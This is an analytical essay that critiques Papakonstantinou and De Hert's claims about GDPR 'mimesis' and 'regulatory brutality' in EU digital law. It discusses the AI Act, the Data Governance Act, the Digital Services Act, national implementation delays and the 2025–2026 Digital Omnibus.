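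Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, wording that closely follows the GDPR's article on automated decisions. AlgoSoc expects the practical impact to be limited, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC says it successfully called for the right. If so, the right is partly a result of lobbying, not just of unimaginative drafting.

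The right to complain in Article 85 of the AI Act also resembles the one in the GDPR, but it works like a complaint under product law. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been infringed can complain to a market surveillance authority. These authorities already had to have procedures for following up complaints about products. Under the GDPR, people who are dissatisfied with a data protection authority's response to their complaint can sue the authority in a national court, but Kaminski and Selbst find no individual right of redress in the AI Act.

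Enforcement of the AI Act remains mostly product surveillance. Article 74 applies the 2019 market surveillance regulation to AI systems and brings in data protection authorities mainly for sensitive public uses such as policing and migration. Where the July 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible, the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority.

By Papakonstantinou and De Hert's rule, the adopted AI Act doesn't imitate the GDPR. Its roles and most of its enforcement come from product law, and only some of its rules resemble the GDPR's. It is still closer in substance to the GDPR than the draft they thought had proved them right, because it now gives affected people a right against deployers.

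A looser concept of mimesis fits this evidence better. Fiorentini's *Rethinking the Institutional Framework for the EU Data Regulations* (2025) describes the relation of the Data Governance Act, the Data Act and the European Health Data Space Regulation to the GDPR as selective "mimesis" and integration. All three are enforced through decentralised systems largely inspired by the GDPR, with some key institutional differences. This concept drops the all-or-nothing rule but supports Papakonstantinou and De Hert on the enforcement of the data laws, where their case is strongest.

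### Is copying harmful?

Papakonstantinou and De Hert think copying the GDPR causes several problems. One company can end up with a different role under each law. Duties can overlap, as the security requirements of data protection and cybersecurity law already do. Each law also brings more state agencies. And Europeans have learned from the GDPR to expect an agency that will listen to their complaints and can fine offenders, so a similar-looking agency without such powers will disappoint them.

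To see how roles accumulate, suppose a company makes tracking devices for delivery vans and sells them with AI software that rates the drivers. A haulage firm buys the devices and uses the ratings to manage its staff, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act.

| Law | Device maker | Haulage firm | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | controller for its own product research, processor for reports to the haulage firm | controller for those reports | data subject |
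| Data Act | data holder | user | no role |
| AI Act | provider | deployer | affected person |

The device maker has four roles under three laws and may have to deal with a different authority for each. The roles also don't correspond across the laws. The driver is the passive party under the GDPR and the AI Act, but the driver's employer holds the rights under the Data Act, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert compare with those of data subjects.

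Most of this burden would remain if the three laws looked nothing alike. The company has so many duties because it sells a device, holds data and builds AI, and the EU regulates each activity separately. Two analyses of EU digital regulation also describe problems that don't depend on laws copying the GDPR. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) finds that the five big digital regulations of 2022 to 2024 are often complementary but "rarely coordinated", and that their overlap with GDPR duties causes tension. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) blames policy conflicts, for example between a thriving data economy and data protection as a fundamental right. Law-makers often don't address these conflicts clearly, so regulators must manage the trade-offs, and they don't always coordinate well.

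Papakonstantinou and De Hert also appeal to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should be at least minimally clear, free of contradictions, relatively constant and possible to obey. These are good reasons to object to contradictory rules, but not to similar ones. Companies would have fewer terms to learn if the drafters of the Data Governance Act had reused the GDPR's terms where they fitted. Instead, the drafters introduced "data holder", which is a problem because it is a new term that only roughly matches the GDPR's "controller".

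The worry about false expectations is more convincing. Someone who knows the GDPR and complains under Article 85 of the AI Act may well expect a decision on their own case and a right to challenge it in court.

Copying the GDPR may also have benefits. The April 2021 post on the European Law Blog concedes that definitional mimesis may be unavoidable and that substantive mimesis may give people continuous protection as technology changes. Miadzvetskaya criticises the concept of mimesis but also sees benefits in the practice, because officials and companies know the GDPR model and drafters can learn from its record. That record is mixed, however, and Fiorentini expects the data laws to repeat the GDPR's enforcement problems or make them worse. Fiorentini proposes a European Data Agency, along with procedural reforms to improve cooperation across sectors.

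De Hert later shifted the emphasis from imitation of the GDPR to poor integration with it. *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023) asks whether EU law-makers integrate the GDPR into newer data laws, deny it or merely mimic it, and argues for careful integration. Poor integration seems a better target for criticism than resemblance. The cross-references between the two impact assessments are a small example of integration, and they should spare a deployer from doing the same work twice, even though the AI Act resembles the GDPR as much as before.

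## Regulatory brutality: how new EU digital law meets national law

Papakonstantinou and De Hert define regulatory brutality as an "almost complete disregard" for national legal systems when the EU regulates technology. They object to the content of the laws, not to how the EU passes them. The EU respects proportionality and subsidiarity. Under subsidiarity, the EU may act outside its exclusive powers only where member states can't achieve an aim well enough themselves and the EU can do better. National governments vote in the Council, and Europeans elect the Parliament. Papakonstantinou and De Hert say these safeguards make brutality impossible in principle.

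The article doesn't explain why national governments would approve laws that fit badly with their own legal systems. Perhaps the ministries that negotiate digital laws in Brussels are seldom the ones that look after courts, police powers and civil service rules at home, but that is a guess.

The article's first example is the 2016 NIS Directive. Most countries had no comparable cybersecurity law, or at best some duties in sectors such as healthcare, so they had to build a system from scratch. The Data Governance Act introduced "data altruism" and new authorities, and defined basic terms such as "data" that national laws must already have defined somewhere. Its explanatory memorandum, the Commission's statement of reasons, never mentions harmonising national laws. The draft AI Act added the category of high-risk systems and another set of authorities.

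Papakonstantinou and De Hert expect mostly administrative trouble. If a country allows only certain bodies to carry out investigations, an EU law that gives investigative powers to a new agency forces the country to rethink the whole arrangement. Staff of an agency that has no proper place in the civil service may have difficulty "getting paid and insured". If courts and agencies get in each other's way, the people the law should protect have to wait longer.

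These problems are plausible, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert document one in only one country, Belgium, and do so in a footnote. Before the GDPR, Belgium enforced data protection through criminal sanctions, civil lawsuits and an authority without coercive powers. It had no experience of administrative fines in this field. Citing a 2021 blog post by De Hert, they write that the GDPR "brutally" forced Belgium to change.

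Denmark and Estonia had a similar problem because their legal systems don't allow administrative fines of the GDPR's kind. Article 83(9) of the GDPR lets national courts impose the fines instead, and the preamble names both countries. The adopted AI Act has a similar clause in Article 99(9). The paper's claim that a new EU law "is not allowed to budge even an inch" is therefore an exaggeration.

### Legislating "in void"

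Papakonstantinou and De Hert attribute regulatory brutality to the absence of national law. Digital technology mostly concerns markets, so the EU has the power to regulate nearly all of it except state security. National rules either don't exist or are too new to have become part of the legal order, so the EU regulates "in void". Normally, member states develop their own laws and the EU later harmonises them, as it did with data protection in 1995, but in digital technology the EU now makes the rules first.

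Papakonstantinou and De Hert conclude that the primacy of EU law has little to do with this brutality. Under this principle, which the Court of Justice established in *Costa v ENEL* in 1964, national courts must set aside national law that conflicts with EU law. Primacy always involves some brutality, since one rule overrides another. But it requires two rules that could both apply to the same facts, and they see no competing national rules for the new digital laws. They describe the result as "pure regulatory brutality", in which the EU introduces a complete system and national law has to make space for it.

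There's a tension here, because a new law can't conflict with national rules that don't exist. In 2021 hardly any country had rules on high-risk AI, but every country had rules on who may search an office, how to appeal against a fine and whom a civil servant answers to. An EU law can therefore fill a gap in AI law and still conflict with national administrative law. Papakonstantinou and De Hert come close to this point when they admit that their examples concern the periphery of the new laws. But where such conflicts arise, the primacy of EU law does matter. If an EU law gives an agency a power of inspection that national law reserves for the police, two rules apply to the same facts and the national one has to yield.

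Brutality concerns what new rules do to existing institutions, so it also differs from maximum harmonisation, which limits national law-makers' freedom by barring them from departing from the EU's rules, even to make them stricter. The NIS Directive set only a minimum standard, which states could exceed, but it still required them to create authorities. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, by contrast, gives online shoppers across the EU the same 14 days to withdraw from a purchase, and ordinary courts can apply that rule without new institutions.

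Papakonstantinou and De Hert's first example, the NIS Directive, is also awkward because they partly blame brutality on the move from directives to regulations, which leave national parliaments less room to adapt. They attribute the lost room to act-ification, but it comes from the legal form, whatever the law is called.

### A necessary evil

The theory behind the term comes from Roger Brownsword's 2019 book *Law, Technology and Society*, which contrasts regulatory-instrumentalist and coherentist attitudes to law-making. Regulatory-instrumentalists judge rules by whether they achieve the policy goal, while coherentists judge them by whether they are consistent with the rest of legal doctrine. Brownsword thinks new technologies are pushing law-makers from coherentism towards instrumentalism, and finds the Commission's instrumentalism perfectly clear.

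Brownsword considers one legal system at a time. Papakonstantinou and De Hert extend the idea to two. They assume that national law is coherentist, because it is older, and that EU technology law is instrumentalist. In their account, brutality results when the two meet. The assumption is fair for a civil code or the general rules of administrative procedure, but much less so for recent national statutes on technology, since national governments also pass laws to get quick results.

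Papakonstantinou and De Hert don't think instrumentalism is necessarily bad. Brownsword associates coherentism with stable communities and not with "the turbulent times of the twenty-first century". Papakonstantinou and De Hert add that other powers are competing to regulate technology and that speed matters. They therefore see some brutality as a "necessary evil" if Europe wants to stay ahead. But they think EU law must not break the basics of any member state's legal system, because the damage to national legal orders and the risk of alienating the people who live under them would then outweigh any gain.

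Papakonstantinou and De Hert give no example of a law that crosses this limit and no method for recognising one, which makes their verdict hard to apply. Belgium, for example, had to replace its whole method of enforcing data protection, which sounds fairly basic, but they don't say whether the GDPR went too far there.

As a remedy, Papakonstantinou and De Hert propose adding a new principle to either the digital laws or the Treaty on European Union. Article 11(3) of the treaty requires the Commission to consult widely so that the EU's actions are coherent and transparent. They would add to it the words "in particular in view of Article 4 para. 2", the provision that protects the national identities of member states. Changing the treaty would take a lot of effort for a small effect, because every member state would have to ratify the change, Article 4(2) already binds the EU, and Article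 11(3) is about the coherence of the EU's own actions. Specific clauses like the one for Denmark and Estonia are more promising, because they deal with a known mismatch with national law and need only an ordinary amendment.

### National laws that came first

Some member states had partly filled the regulatory void before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017, passed three years before the Commission proposed the EU act, required large social networks to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Austria followed with a similar law, in force from 2021. In August 2021 France passed rules that deliberately anticipated the EU's and were due to expire once those applied. The preamble to the Digital Services Act gives the spread of such national laws as a reason for EU action, so the EU followed its usual pattern of harmonising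 what member states had begun.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer that such laws have too short a history to cause "insurmountable difficulties" when EU law replaces them. Germany's experience supports this. In May 2024 Germany repealed most of the NetzDG and moved supervision from the Federal Office of Justice to the Federal Network Agency, with no obvious damage to the rest of German law. But the answer also weakens the charge of brutality, because replacing a law does little harm when a country can do it so easily. And since digital technology is recent, nearly any national law on it could count as too young to cause such difficulties.

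Section 19a of Germany's competition act, by contrast, stayed in force after the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act. It allows the Federal Cartel Office to designate companies of paramount significance across markets and then forbid practices such as favouring their own services. The German government published its draft in 2020, before the Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act that December, and the section took effect in January 2021. The Digital Markets Act generally stops member states from imposing further obligations on gatekeepers to ensure fair and contestable markets, but Article 1(6) allows national competition rules of this type. The Cartel Office has continued to use section 19a, and by the end of 2024 it had designated Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

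Papakonstantinou and De Hert wrongly list breach notification among the GDPR novelties "unheard of" in national law. German companies had to report certain serious breaches from 2009, and the Netherlands introduced a general duty in January 2016, before the EU adopted the GDPR. Their account of cybersecurity also needs qualifying. The Czech Republic passed a law requiring incident reports in 2014 and Germany passed one in 2015, though the Commission had proposed the NIS Directive in 2013 and both countries may have been preparing for it.

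Austria's platform law shows how existing EU law can help discourage national legislation. Google, Meta and TikTok, which have their European headquarters in Ireland, challenged the law. In November 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 a country can't impose general obligations of this kind on platforms established in another member state. The case thus involved a conflict between national and EU rules, which supposedly doesn't arise in this field. Member states must also notify the Commission of draft rules on online services, and they may have to wait a year if the EU is planning its own. Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest that national law-makers hold back because they expect EU law to supersede theirs. That seems right, but older EU law also gave them less to gain from legislating first.

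### Why national authorities are late

If new EU laws fit badly with national law, member states should have trouble setting up the authorities that these laws require. The Commission's proceedings against member states show that they do.

| Law | What member states had to do | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | name responsible authorities | September 2023 | proceedings against 18 states in May 2024 |
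| Digital Services Act | name a Digital Services Coordinator and give it powers | February 2024 | proceedings against 12 states by July 2024, five of which the Commission referred to the Court of Justice in May 2025 |
| NIS 2 Directive | pass national legislation | October 2024 | proceedings against 23 states in November 2024 |
| AI Act | name national authorities | August 2025 | delays that the Commission cited in November 2025 when it proposed to postpone rules |

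Cybersecurity remained a problem. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, published in November 2026, mentions action against specific member states over cybersecurity laws in the previous reporting year.

Missed deadlines are weak evidence of legal misfit, however. The Commission opens hundreds of cases a year over late directives on all sorts of subjects. The worst figure in the table also belongs to a directive, the form that gives countries most room to adapt. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because a directive needs a full national law, while a regulation may need only a short one to name an authority and set penalties.)

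The five referrals under the Digital Services Act concerned Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal. Poland had not named a coordinator, and the other four had named one without giving it the powers it needed. None of the five had set penalties. A government can usually pick an agency quickly, but granting powers and setting penalties require legislation, which needs parliamentary time and a majority.

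In January 2026 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed a bill to implement the Digital Services Act. He objected that it would let officials, rather than courts, decide what to remove from the internet. The Digital Services Act leaves it to national law to decide who may order a removal, so Poland could have given that power to judges. The dispute was mainly about a choice Polish politicians had made, rather than a clash between EU law and Polish legal principles.

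Belgium is better evidence for Papakonstantinou and De Hert. Media law there belongs to the language communities, so the federal government couldn't give one agency the whole job and had to negotiate a cooperation agreement with them. Germany had similar trouble with independent data protection authorities. It argued that state supervision of these authorities was part of democracy, because officials must answer to parliament through the government. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2010. The case concerned the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which Papakonstantinou and De Hert single out as a "notable exception" to brutality because it grew out of national laws. The Directive still contained a requirement that Germany found alien.

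Lack of money can't be the whole explanation either, since Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden were among the twelve states the Commission pursued over the Digital Services Act. Hostility to the law can't fully explain it, as Denmark's case shows. In 2025 Denmark was early to legislate, naming authorities for the first parts of the AI Act. But in August 2026, when rules on chatbots and manipulated images began to apply, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark hadn't yet designated a national supervisor and that Danes had no route for complaints. The gap presumably concerned the newer rules. A willing and well-run country can fall behind because the EU's deadlines arrive in stages and each stage needs its own legislation.

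A better test would compare the explanatory notes that accompany each country's implementing laws. If legal misfit were the main cause of delay, the notes should describe changes to general rules on inspections, civil servants or appeals, and the late countries should have made more of these changes than the punctual ones.

### New confidence and the Digital Omnibus

Papakonstantinou and De Hert end their article by tracing all three traits to "new-found confidence" among EU law-makers. With names like "Digital Services Act", law-makers address Europeans directly, without national parliaments in between. They copy the GDPR because they have faith in a model that worked. Their brutality shows that they are willing to impose new rules on national legal systems "no matter the cost". The traits are early signs of a new paradigm in EU law-making, and the authors feel sure that these traits "will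 not subside any time soon".

Confidence is one possible motive, but Papakonstantinou and De Hert infer it from the laws alone. Anxiety about American platforms, or about 27 diverging national laws, could have led to much the same texts. They also say that none of the traits existed a few years earlier, yet they give the 1996 Database Directive as a smaller-scale example of brutality. That directive created a property right in databases that was new to national law.

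The two Digital Omnibus proposals of November 2025 are the first big test of the prediction. An omnibus is a single law that amends many others. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, traces the proposals to the competitiveness agenda that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy, and cites the Commission's estimate that they would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. Papakonstantinou and De Hert's article and book predate the proposals, so any bearing on their thesis is an inference.

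The proposal on AI is now law. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). According to Rijo, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products already under EU safety law to August 2028. The Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards became available, but Parliament insisted on fixed ones. The amendment also bans AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

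The delay is a concession to national readiness, since one of the Commission's reasons for it was that national authorities were running late. That fits badly with a law-maker who presses on "no matter the cost". But the same amendment took work away from national authorities by giving the Commission's AI Office sole charge of AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of those inside very large online platforms. Digital Policy Alert dates this exclusive competence from 2 August 2026. Central supervision avoids some misfit with national administration by bypassing it, which gives little sign that the EU law-maker has lost confidence.

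The data proposal was still pending in early December 2026. It would merge the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data into the Data Act and repeal most of a 2019 regulation on online platforms and their business users. It would also amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify anyone from it.

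The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. They kept the GDPR's existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also rejected a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents, preferring national portals that respect differences between national laws. Here the Council changed the substance of a digital law to suit national systems, as Papakonstantinou and De Hert would want. Parliament hasn't yet adopted a position, so the final negotiations can't begin. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, reported in December that Parliament's talks had paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group.

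Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported in July that industry finds the simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, points out that the Commission proposed the Omnibus without a comprehensive impact assessment. An instrumentalist legislator can deregulate as hastily as regulate, so the attitude that Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe may have outlasted the policy it served in 2022.

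The Omnibus contradicts the idea that the EU would keep adding to its digital laws, but it doesn't return the subject to national parliaments. The merged rules would stay in an EU regulation, and the Omnibus would repeal most of the 2019 platform regulation because the Digital Services Act already covers much of the same material. The European Commission says Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, intends to continue with a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation, which will also take the form of EU law.
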